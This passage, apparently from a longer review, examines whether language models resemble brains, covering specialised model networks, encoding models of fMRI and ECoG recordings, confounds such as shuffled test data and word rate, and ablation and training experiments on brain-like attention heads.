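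The paper proposes a more direct test, which starts with patients and matches them to damaged models. If people with semantic problems consistently matched models with damage in the middle layers, and people with phonological problems matched models with damage in other layers, then brains and models would divide language processing in at least one similar way.

### From a similarity to a general principle

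Han and colleagues conclude from their results that the brain's division into specialised networks may be a general solution to the problem of intelligence. Some features of the brain seem to be accidents of evolution. For example, people who lose a hemisphere early in life can develop close to normally, so intelligence doesn't require two. But specialised networks appear in virtually every healthy brain. If they also appear in a system with a different origin, they may have arisen in both because they are useful, as echolocation did in bats and whales.

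They use this to question the idea that neurons in the brain specialise to save energy. Neural activity uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and activating only the neurons that a task needs saves some of it. Nothing in language models' training penalises active neurons, so specialisation can arise without a need to save energy. This supports only the claim that saving energy isn't necessary for specialisation. It may still be one of the causes in brains.

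Han and colleagues propose interference as the alternative explanation. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require logic, an understanding of motives and the physics of a bullet at once, and these computations could disrupt one another if they used the same neurons. Learning about one subject could also overwrite what the model has learned about another. The language results fit this account, because predicting any text requires grammar along with other abilities, and language neurons overlap least with the rest. But two kinds of reasoning that rarely occur in the same passage could share neurons without disrupting each other while the model processes text. If disruption during processing explains the separation, the domains that most often occur together should be the most separate, but nobody has tested that.

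The argument from separate origins is weaker for language models than for bats and whales. Human brains produced the text that the models learn from, and people tend to write about mathematics, feelings and physical objects in different places and in different words. A model that assigned neurons by topic would also separate these domains, and the lobes in Gemma do show a division between kinds of document. The six models are not independent cases either, since all are transformers trained on broadly similar text. That text could explain why the pattern of overlap between tasks is so similar across the models.

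Han and colleagues also cite some evidence that doesn't depend on text: image models that developed separate subnetworks for faces and objects, and small recurrent networks in which some neurons were used for only one of several tasks. These results support the idea that a network trained on different tasks will often use partly different units for them, but they don't show that intelligence tends towards the same four divisions as the human brain.

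The choice of tasks also favours finding four groups. Han and colleagues selected tasks to represent four brain networks, then set the clustering algorithm to form four clusters, so the result doesn't show that there are only four groups. The collection has few problems that belong to two domains at once, such as splitting a restaurant bill fairly among friends. Adding many of these would show whether the boundaries between groups are real or only reflect gaps between the chosen tasks.

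The human side of the comparison is also partly an assumption. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, and that they assigned these tasks to brain networks from general knowledge of each network. The study therefore compares overlaps measured in models with overlaps expected in people.

Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by training two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on text in which every sum appears in a story about people's feelings. If arithmetic shared many more neurons with social reasoning in the second model, the training text would explain much of the division. If the two still used separate neurons, the explanation based on interference between computations would look stronger. Han and colleagues suggest a test that needs no new training. Researchers would use a model's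 neurons to predict which brain network an unfamiliar task will engage, then scan people doing the task to check.

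## Comparisons of model activations with brain recordings

Han and colleagues compared models with brain networks that neuroscientists had already mapped. Other researchers record people's brains while they read or listen to a text, give the same text to a language model, and score how well the model's activations predict the recordings. Claims that language models and brains process language in similar ways are often based on this score.

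### How an encoding model works

An encoding model predicts recorded brain activity from a language model's activations. For example, *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) used brain recordings of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. The recordings were made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The scanner took an image about every two seconds, which gave roughly 33,000 values for each voxel.

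Cheng and Antonello gave a language model every word of the stories with at least 256 tokens of context, and saved the activations of each layer. Several words can fall within one image, so they resampled the activations to one vector per image. Blood oxygen lags behind neural activity by a few seconds, so they predicted each image from the vectors of the four images before it. For every voxel, they then looked for the weights w that minimise

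Σ (y − x · w)² + λ|w|²

where x contains the activations for one image, y is the voxel's response and λ is a constant. The first term measures the prediction error and the second penalises large weights. This method, ridge regression, matters when there are few recordings. One widely used dataset has responses to 384 sentences, while the activations of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, have 1,600 dimensions. With more weights than sentences, a map without the penalty could reproduce the responses perfectly even if they were random numbers. For the same reason, only the score on text left out of the fitting counts. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, or the share of variance that the predictions explain.

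Even a perfect model could not predict brain recordings exactly, because a person's brain responds a little differently each time the same story plays. Suppose half of the variance in a voxel's response comes from the story and half from noise. The best possible model would then explain 50 per cent of the variance, a correlation of 0.71. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling and can estimate it by playing a story several times and comparing the responses. A model that explains 30 per cent of this voxel's variance explains 60 per cent of the explainable variance. Some studies divide their scores by the ceiling and others don't, so the scores are not directly comparable.

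An encoding model is in effect a linear probe with brain responses as its labels. It shares the main weakness of probes, which is that we can't tell from a high score which information in the activations produced it.

### An early explanation

*The Neural Architecture of Language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. According to *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-2 XL performed best and explained 100 per cent of the explainable variance in one dataset. Schrimpf and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word. Models with random weights also did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer architecture itself makes a model more brain-like.

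In *Brains and Algorithms Partially Converge in Natural Language Processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) also found that models that predicted words better tended to predict brain activity better. These models predicted brain responses better than word2vec, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

In many studies, the layer that best matches brain recordings is near the middle of the model. If next-word prediction fully explained the match, the last layer should match best, because the model computes its prediction from that layer.

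### Deeper layers and later brain activity

Since every layer can have its own encoding model, researchers can also ask whether the order of the layers corresponds to anything in the brain. fMRI is too slow to follow the processing of single words. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) used electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes directly on the brain's surface. They recorded from nine epilepsy patients, who had electrodes for medical reasons, while the patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words.

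The analysis covered four language-related regions, in which seven of the patients had electrodes. Goldstein and colleagues included an electrode only if static word vectors could predict its signal. They reduced the activations of each GPT-2 XL layer to 50 dimensions. They then used ordinary linear regression to predict the signal from these activations at lags from two seconds before a word's onset to two seconds after it, in steps of 25 milliseconds. With 48 layers and 161 lags, they fitted 7,728 encoding models per electrode. For each layer, they found the lag at which its activations predicted the signal most accurately.

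In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, layer 22 gave the best predictions overall. But the early layers' predictions peaked earlier, closer to the word's onset, than the late layers' did. The table gives the rank correlation between a layer's depth and the lag of its peak, for the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly.

| Region | Electrodes | Correlation between depth and lag |
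|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the early auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 |

The peaks were farthest apart in the temporal pole, at about 100 milliseconds before the word's onset for layer 1 and 400 milliseconds after it for layer 48. A peak before the onset could mean that the listener anticipated the word or that both the brain and the model's activations still reflected the preceding words. The peaks came in the same order with Llama 2, and for words that GPT-2 XL had failed to predict. *Author Correction* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2026) replaced a wrongly rendered figure and left the results unchanged.

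Deeper layers could match later brain activity even without any similarity in how the model and the brain process language. This would happen if early layers represented the previous word, late layers represented the current one, and the layers between them represented a mixture. To test this explanation, Goldstein and colleagues made 10,000 sets of artificial layers by mixing the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers showed a significantly stronger relationship between depth and lag than the artificial ones (p < 0.01).

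This control is more convincing than the p-values for the correlations. Some of those p-values are below 10⁻²⁰, but they assume that the 48 layers are independent observations, and neighbouring layers are very similar. A mixed model that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients also showed an effect of depth.

Goldstein and colleagues also built vectors for the sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning of each word, and found that these traditional levels of analysis did not peak in a reliable order. This comparison is weaker evidence about linguistic theory than it may seem, because even a perfect sequence would barely be significant when four levels have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into the expected order.

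*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path...* (2025) reports that the match between layers of Llama-3.2 3B and moments in the brain recordings grew as the researchers increased the context from one word to 1,000. Word predictability alone could not explain the match.

These results show an order of processing but no boundaries between stages. Some groups of layers in GPT-2 XL peaked at the same lag, but this may only reflect the limited time resolution of the recordings. The order also arises differently in the two systems, since a transformer passes a word through a series of layers, each with its own weights, while the sequence in the brain unfolds over time within a single region. Goldstein and colleagues therefore suggest that a recurrent network, which applies the same units repeatedly, may be a better model of how such a region is built.

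### Why the middle layers predict best

Cheng and Antonello looked to the geometry of the layers to explain why some predict brain recordings better than others. In three OPT models and Pythia 6.9B, they compared each layer's brain score with its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe where its activations lie. The two rose and fell together across layers, with average correlations between 0.85 and 0.96 in the four models.

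Cheng and Antonello also used the tuned lens to measure how well each layer could predict the next token. In OPT-1.3b, the brain score peaked at layer 17, and the error in predicting the next token started to fall steeply at the same layer. They conclude that models work in two phases. In the first, the model combines words into an increasingly abstract description of the text, which raises both the dimension and the brain score. In the second, it narrows this description down to a prediction, and both fall. The change between phases was more gradual in Pythia.

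Any two quantities that peak in the middle layers will correlate across layers, whether or not they are related. Tracking them during training gives a better test, because the peak in dimension moves as a model learns. In Pythia 6.9B, the peak settled at layer 13, which also best predicted the brain recordings. Across nine checkpoints, dimension and brain score had a correlation of 0.94, though this is partly because both grow with training.

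*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) extended the analysis to six language models, three speech models and ECoG recordings, which appear to come from the same nine patients that Goldstein and colleagues studied. In each model, the layer with the highest dimension was within five layers of the layer with the highest brain score, and usually within one.

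They then used intrinsic dimension and next-token error together to explain the differences in brain score between layers. In the fMRI data, an increase of one standard deviation in dimension went with an increase of 0.63 in the brain score, and the error added nothing. In the ECoG data, the effects of dimension and error were 0.97 and 0.26, respectively. This is strong evidence against next-token prediction as the direct cause, but only weak evidence for dimension in particular. The error falls steadily from the first layer to the last, so it could not account for a score that rises and then falls. Many other properties that peak in the middle layers would also have explained the score better than the error did.

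Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also assigned a random vector to each word and transformed these vectors into feature spaces of increasing dimension. These spaces contained nothing learned from language, and their brain score levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04 as their dimension increased. The best layers of the trained models reached more than 0.1 with lower dimensions. High dimension therefore results from rich features and does not itself make activations predict the brain.

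The researchers also trained one layer of a speech model, WavLM, to predict fMRI responses directly. Its brain score rose, as intended, and so did its intrinsic dimension and the accuracy of probes for meaning. This model could therefore learn features that helped predict brain responses and that its original training had not taught it.

*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that larger models better predict ECoG activity recorded during a 30-minute story, and that the layers that predict it best come earlier relative to model depth. This fits the two-phase account if larger models need a smaller share of their layers to build the abstract description.

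### Smooth paths through a sentence

In *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the geometry within single sentences. They followed Pythia models with 70 million to one billion parameters through 19 training checkpoints and compared them with fMRI recordings of five people reading 1,000 sentences.

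One of their measures was the entropy that Skean and colleagues used, which is low when a few directions account for most of the variation among a sentence's tokens. The other was curvature, the average angle by which the path through activation space turns from one token to the next. If the activations for three successive tokens are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the path is straight and its curvature is 0 degrees. If the third is instead (1, 1), the path turns by 90 degrees.

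During training, the layers of the largest model separated into two groups. Layers 4 to 15 had low entropy and curvature, and the rest had higher values. The researchers had set the clustering algorithm to form two groups, so the number of groups isn't a finding. Layers 4 to 15 predicted brain activity better than the others in all the language regions. This advantage appeared almost at once in the temporal regions and more gradually in the frontal ones.

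Cheng and Antonello found high intrinsic dimension across texts in the layers that best predict brain recordings. As with Skean and colleagues' results, this is compatible with low entropy within a sentence.

The result for entropy is less stable than the contrast between the two groups suggests. Brain scores rise during training, so anything else that changes steadily during training will correlate with them. When Liu and colleagues controlled for training progress and for fixed differences between layers, lower curvature still went with higher scores, and for the largest model this was significant in four of six comparisons. The relationship with entropy reversed, with higher entropy going with higher scores in several regions. Curvature was also an unreliable predictor in the two smallest models, where higher curvature often went with higher scores. Low curvature is the better supported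 predictor, but only for the larger models in one family.

### Features that are useful for many purposes

Antonello and Huth argued in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, first published in 2022, that a model can predict brain activity without working like a brain. In their view, a model trained to predict the next word discovers generally useful features of language, some of which also help predict brain responses. The match between model and brain would then be no evidence that the brain learned those features by predicting words.

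If a person listens to a story that alternates between dialogue and descriptions of empty landscapes, a brain region involved in understanding other people will respond more to the dialogue. A language model's activations will also differ between the two, because they use different words. A linear map can then predict the region's responses from the model's activations, even if the listener learned the distinction by talking to people and the model learned it by completing sentences.

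This argument fits the advantage of middle layers, which Skean and colleagues also found on tasks unrelated to brains. Predicting an fMRI signal may be another task on which middle layers do best. The two-phase account largely elaborates the same view, since it attributes the match to abstract features rather than to a shared goal. If it is right, the brain score reflects a real but modest similarity, which is that the model and the brain distinguish similar things in a text.

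### Neighbouring sentences in the test data

A more damaging objection is that part of the score may not reflect language. Feghhi and colleagues reexamined the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, focusing on one in which people read short passages in a scanner. Earlier studies of these data had shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test sets.

Brain signals drift slowly, so successive measurements resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Suppose a voxel's responses to the four sentences of a passage are 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the third sentence is in the test set. Averaging its two neighbours gives 12 without using the text. Sentences from the same passage also have similar activations in a language model, so the linear map can predict the response to a test sentence from the responses to its neighbours in a similar way.

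To find out how much the shortcut contributes, Feghhi and colleagues built features that contained no words. Sentences from the same passage had overlapping features, more so if they were close together, and sentences from different passages shared none. With shuffled data, these features predicted the brain recordings better than GPT-2 XL did.

| Measurement | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
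| Participants | 9 | 6 |
| Sentences | 384 | 243 |
| Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance that the wordless features also explain | 81.5% | 62.7% |
| Increase in explained variance from adding GPT-2 XL to the wordless features | 15.3% | 37.7% |
| Correlation between layer scores with shuffled and with unshuffled data | −0.93 | −0.76 |

The last row shows that shuffling can change which layers appear to do best. With shuffled data, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL did best. When the researchers kept each passage entirely in either the training set or the test set, the middle layers did best. Shuffling therefore hid the middle layers' advantage rather than creating it.

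### Sentence length, position and word rate

Keeping passages together doesn't remove every confound. Feghhi and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-2 XL's success at predicting brain activity depended entirely on sentence length and position in the passage. These two features alone predicted brain activity better than any combination that included the untrained model. After correction for the number of tests, the model did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel.

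GPT-2 can represent sentence length even with random weights. The nonlinear function in its MLPs turns inputs centred on zero into outputs with a positive average, so when researchers add up the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, longer sentences get larger totals. An untrained GPT-2 also represents position, because it adds a different vector to the token at each position. These findings remove the main support for the idea that the transformer design is brain-like in itself.

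For the trained model, Feghhi and colleagues conclude that length, position and static word vectors account for most of the score on this dataset. Information about word sense and sentence structure adds a small amount. Static vectors represent meaning, so their contribution isn't spurious, but it requires none of the processing that distinguishes a transformer from word2vec.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025) examined a wider range of models, methods and recordings in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. They report that shuffled data contributed to influential but spurious findings, and that the way researchers extract activations can favour some types of model over others. Position and word rate (the number of words a person hears or reads in a given time) were competitive with trained language models at predicting the recordings, and fully accounted for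 the success of untrained models.

Word rate is a particularly important confound in studies of natural speech. When a speaker talks faster, the auditory and language regions have more to process, and each fMRI image covers more words. Testing on separate stories doesn't remove the confound, because speakers speed up and slow down in all of them. Researchers can control for it by including word rate as a competing predictor and counting only the language model's additional contribution to the prediction.

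### Replies to the objections

Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that many studies avoid these mistakes. An open review of their paper appeared in *Open reviews* (2025), on the website of Samuel Nastase, one of Goldstein's coauthors. According to the review, shuffling is indeed an error for almost any data recorded over time, but the affected results come from a particular thread of papers rather than the whole field.

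The studies of middle layers partly support this. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tested their encoding models on three stories not used for fitting, so drift within a story could not help the models' predictions. Goldstein and colleagues divided the podcast's words into ten non-overlapping sets, which prevents information from leaking between them only if each set is an unbroken stretch of the story. Even if some information leaked, it isn't obvious why this would make deeper layers peak later.

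*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) addresses a different worry, that activations could fit anything because they have so many dimensions. The correlations with fMRI persisted after Parra reduced the number of dimensions, and also under new measures of similarity. They were also specific to models trained on human language.

*Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (Merlin and Toneva, 2022) also responds to the claim that single words explain most of the score. It compares a model's brain score on normal text with its score on scrambled text. Scrambling leaves the words unchanged, so any difference must come from next-word prediction or from other information that depends on context, such as how words combine. After further comparisons to separate these two, Merlin and Toneva conclude that neither single words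 nor next-word prediction fully explains the match.

These replies are compatible with the criticism, because context can make a real contribution that is much smaller than the original scores implied. The size of that contribution depends on the dataset, and researchers cannot determine it from a raw brain score without competing predictors.

### Removing the attention heads that resemble the brain

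A brain score describes only what activations contain, even when it is free of confounds. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the parts of a model that resemble the brain are also necessary for its performance. They ranked attention heads by their similarity to brain activity during a task, removed them, and measured the model's performance on the same task.

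In the human version, people saw a row of seven icons that followed one of eight patterns and chose the missing eighth icon. If each letter stands for one icon, AAABAAA continues with B. The original study recruited 25 adults for up to 400 trials each and recorded their eye movements and electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. Each time a participant looked at an icon, the researchers took 600 milliseconds of the signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the head. They averaged these signals for each pattern and calculated how much each pair of averages differed, which gave 28 distances.

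The 17 language models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and came mainly from the Llama and Qwen families. They received the same patterns as words or symbols, after three solved examples. Pinier and colleagues gave every head three scores:

- The brain score is the rank correlation between the distances in the head's outputs and those in the EEG.
- The patching score measures how much the head's average output, inserted into a prompt with a scrambled pattern, raises the probability of the right answer. The heads with the highest scores are function-vector heads, which help the model carry out the task that its examples demonstrate.
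- The concept score measures how consistently the head represents the same pattern across English words, German words and symbols, and across two answer formats. The heads with the highest scores are concept-vector heads.

Brain scores were almost unrelated to patching scores. The rank correlation averaged 0.017 and did not exceed 0.077 in any model. The correlation between brain scores and concept scores averaged 0.10 and ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in all the Llama models and negative in the Qwen models trained to follow instructions.

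The researchers then removed heads in order of each score by setting their outputs to zero, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the largest average difference.

| Order of removal | Extra loss compared with random heads | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score (function-vector heads first) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
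| Concept score (concept-vector heads first) | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 125 of the 5,120 heads in order of patching score reduced accuracy from 71.5 per cent to below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while removing heads in order of brain score did about as much damage as removing random ones. In 15 of the 17 models, however, removing brain-like heads did more damage than removing random ones.

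The comparison favours function-vector heads because the researchers selected them for their effect on the answer to this same task. Removing them does 42.6 points of damage, which is close to the most that could be expected from removing that many heads. Random heads are the fairer baseline, and the heads identified by the brain score matter somewhat more than those.

The brain score is probably also noisy, because it depends on 28 non-independent distances from one group average of one EEG signal. Pinier and colleagues point out that this signal may reflect visual inspection, attention and difficulty as well as reasoning. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, so a value of 0.017 doesn't prove that there is no underlying relationship. The rank correlation also weights all heads equally, including the many that probably have almost no effect on the answer and whose order is largely arbitrary.

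### A resemblance without a function

The attention patterns of the most brain-like heads show more clearly how similarity to the brain can mislead. In Llama-3.1-70B, most of the top 20 heads were either repetition heads, which attended mainly to recurring symbols, such as the As in AAABAAA, or novelty heads, which attended to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B.

People also looked longer at the distinctive icon. The attention of novelty heads correlated with human gaze in all 17 models, with an average correlation of 0.37, while the attention of repetition heads correlated negatively. Yet removing novelty heads reduced accuracy less than removing random heads over most of the range tested. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was still 63.5 per cent after 800 novelty heads were removed, but below 50 per cent after 800 random heads were removed. Tests on eight other tasks, including retrieval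 and ordinary prose, found no evidence that the model depended on novelty heads.

In five of the eight patterns, the distinctive symbol is also the right answer, so people may look at it because it stands out or because it is correct. The heads' attention matched human gaze much more closely in those five patterns. A model's heads can therefore attend to the same place as a person without the model using the information from there. Pinier and colleagues suggest that one reason is that softmax forces every head to distribute its attention over the available tokens, so a head can have a recognisable attention pattern even if its output has little influence.

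Repetition heads contributed more, with an extra loss of up to 11.2 points. But removing 130 of them from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy by only 5.5 points. A classifier could still identify the pattern from later concept-vector heads every time, so the information evidently reached those heads by other routes as well.

### Training a model away from the brain

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this one. They trained models to become worse at predicting brain activity, instead of removing components, and tested what else the models lost. They used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, with fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio programme.

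During this training, each model continued to predict words while an added component learned to predict the fMRI signal from the model's last layer. The method, gradient reversal, updates the added component to improve its predictions, but updates the language model to make its activations less useful for predicting the signal. The control models went through the same procedure with the fMRI images in shuffled order, so the training did not push them to lose information about the brain's responses to the text.

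Merlin and Toneva compared control models with "misaligned" models, which had been trained to match brain recordings less well. They used only pairs that predicted words about equally well but clearly differed in their brain scores, and trained probes on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse. Overall, probes did significantly better on the control models. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama but weaker for GPT-2, where it was just short of significance for the *Harry Potter* recordings (p = 0.055) and inconsistent for the radio stories, for which the training had reduced the match with the brain less. Averaged over models and recordings, the differences within individual areas such as grammar and meaning were not significant.

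In the reverse experiment, models trained to better predict brain recordings outperformed the controls in every setting and the unmodified models in most settings.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. However, they measured competence by how well probes performed, so their experiment shows that linguistic information became harder to decode, not that the models became worse at writing or understanding language. The comparison was designed so that the models predicted words in the held-out text about as well as the controls did.

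The controls may also have changed less, since shuffled images are nearly impossible to predict from the text and the reversed training had little to remove. Some of the damage could come from removing any large amount of information, whether or not it resembles the brain's. A control that removed as much information of another kind would separate these explanations.

### How both results can hold

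Pinier and colleagues note that their findings need not conflict with those of Merlin and Toneva, because the two studies differ in brain data, interventions and measures of success. The difference in interventions may matter most. If 100 attention heads all pass on whether a noun is singular or plural, removing the ten that most resemble the brain leaves 90 copies, and performance barely changes. Training the whole model to eliminate that information affects every copy, so a probe for grammatical number will fail.

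On this reading, the information that a model shares with the brain can be useful even though the model can do without individual heads that resemble the brain. At least one model has this kind of redundancy, since it retains pattern information after its repetition heads are removed.

The two studies also concern different kinds of brain activity. The fMRI signal in language regions during reading depends on grammar and meaning, so removing the features that predict it will also remove much of the information a linguistic probe uses. We would expect this from Antonello and Huth's argument, because features that are useful for many purposes should be useful for both predicting the signal and linguistic probing. The frontal EEG signal during a visual puzzle may depend more on where people look and how hard they find the pattern, which is information a model can represent without using it to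 find the answer.

Neither study shows that models and brains carry out the same operations. Researchers could compare the studies more directly by removing the heads that best match fMRI recordings of reading, then testing the model on the same linguistic datasets. If removing these heads hurt performance only a little, but training the model against the same recordings hurt it a lot, redundancy would be the likely explanation. If both hurt performance a lot, the contrast between the studies would more likely come from the difference between reading a story and completing a row of icons.
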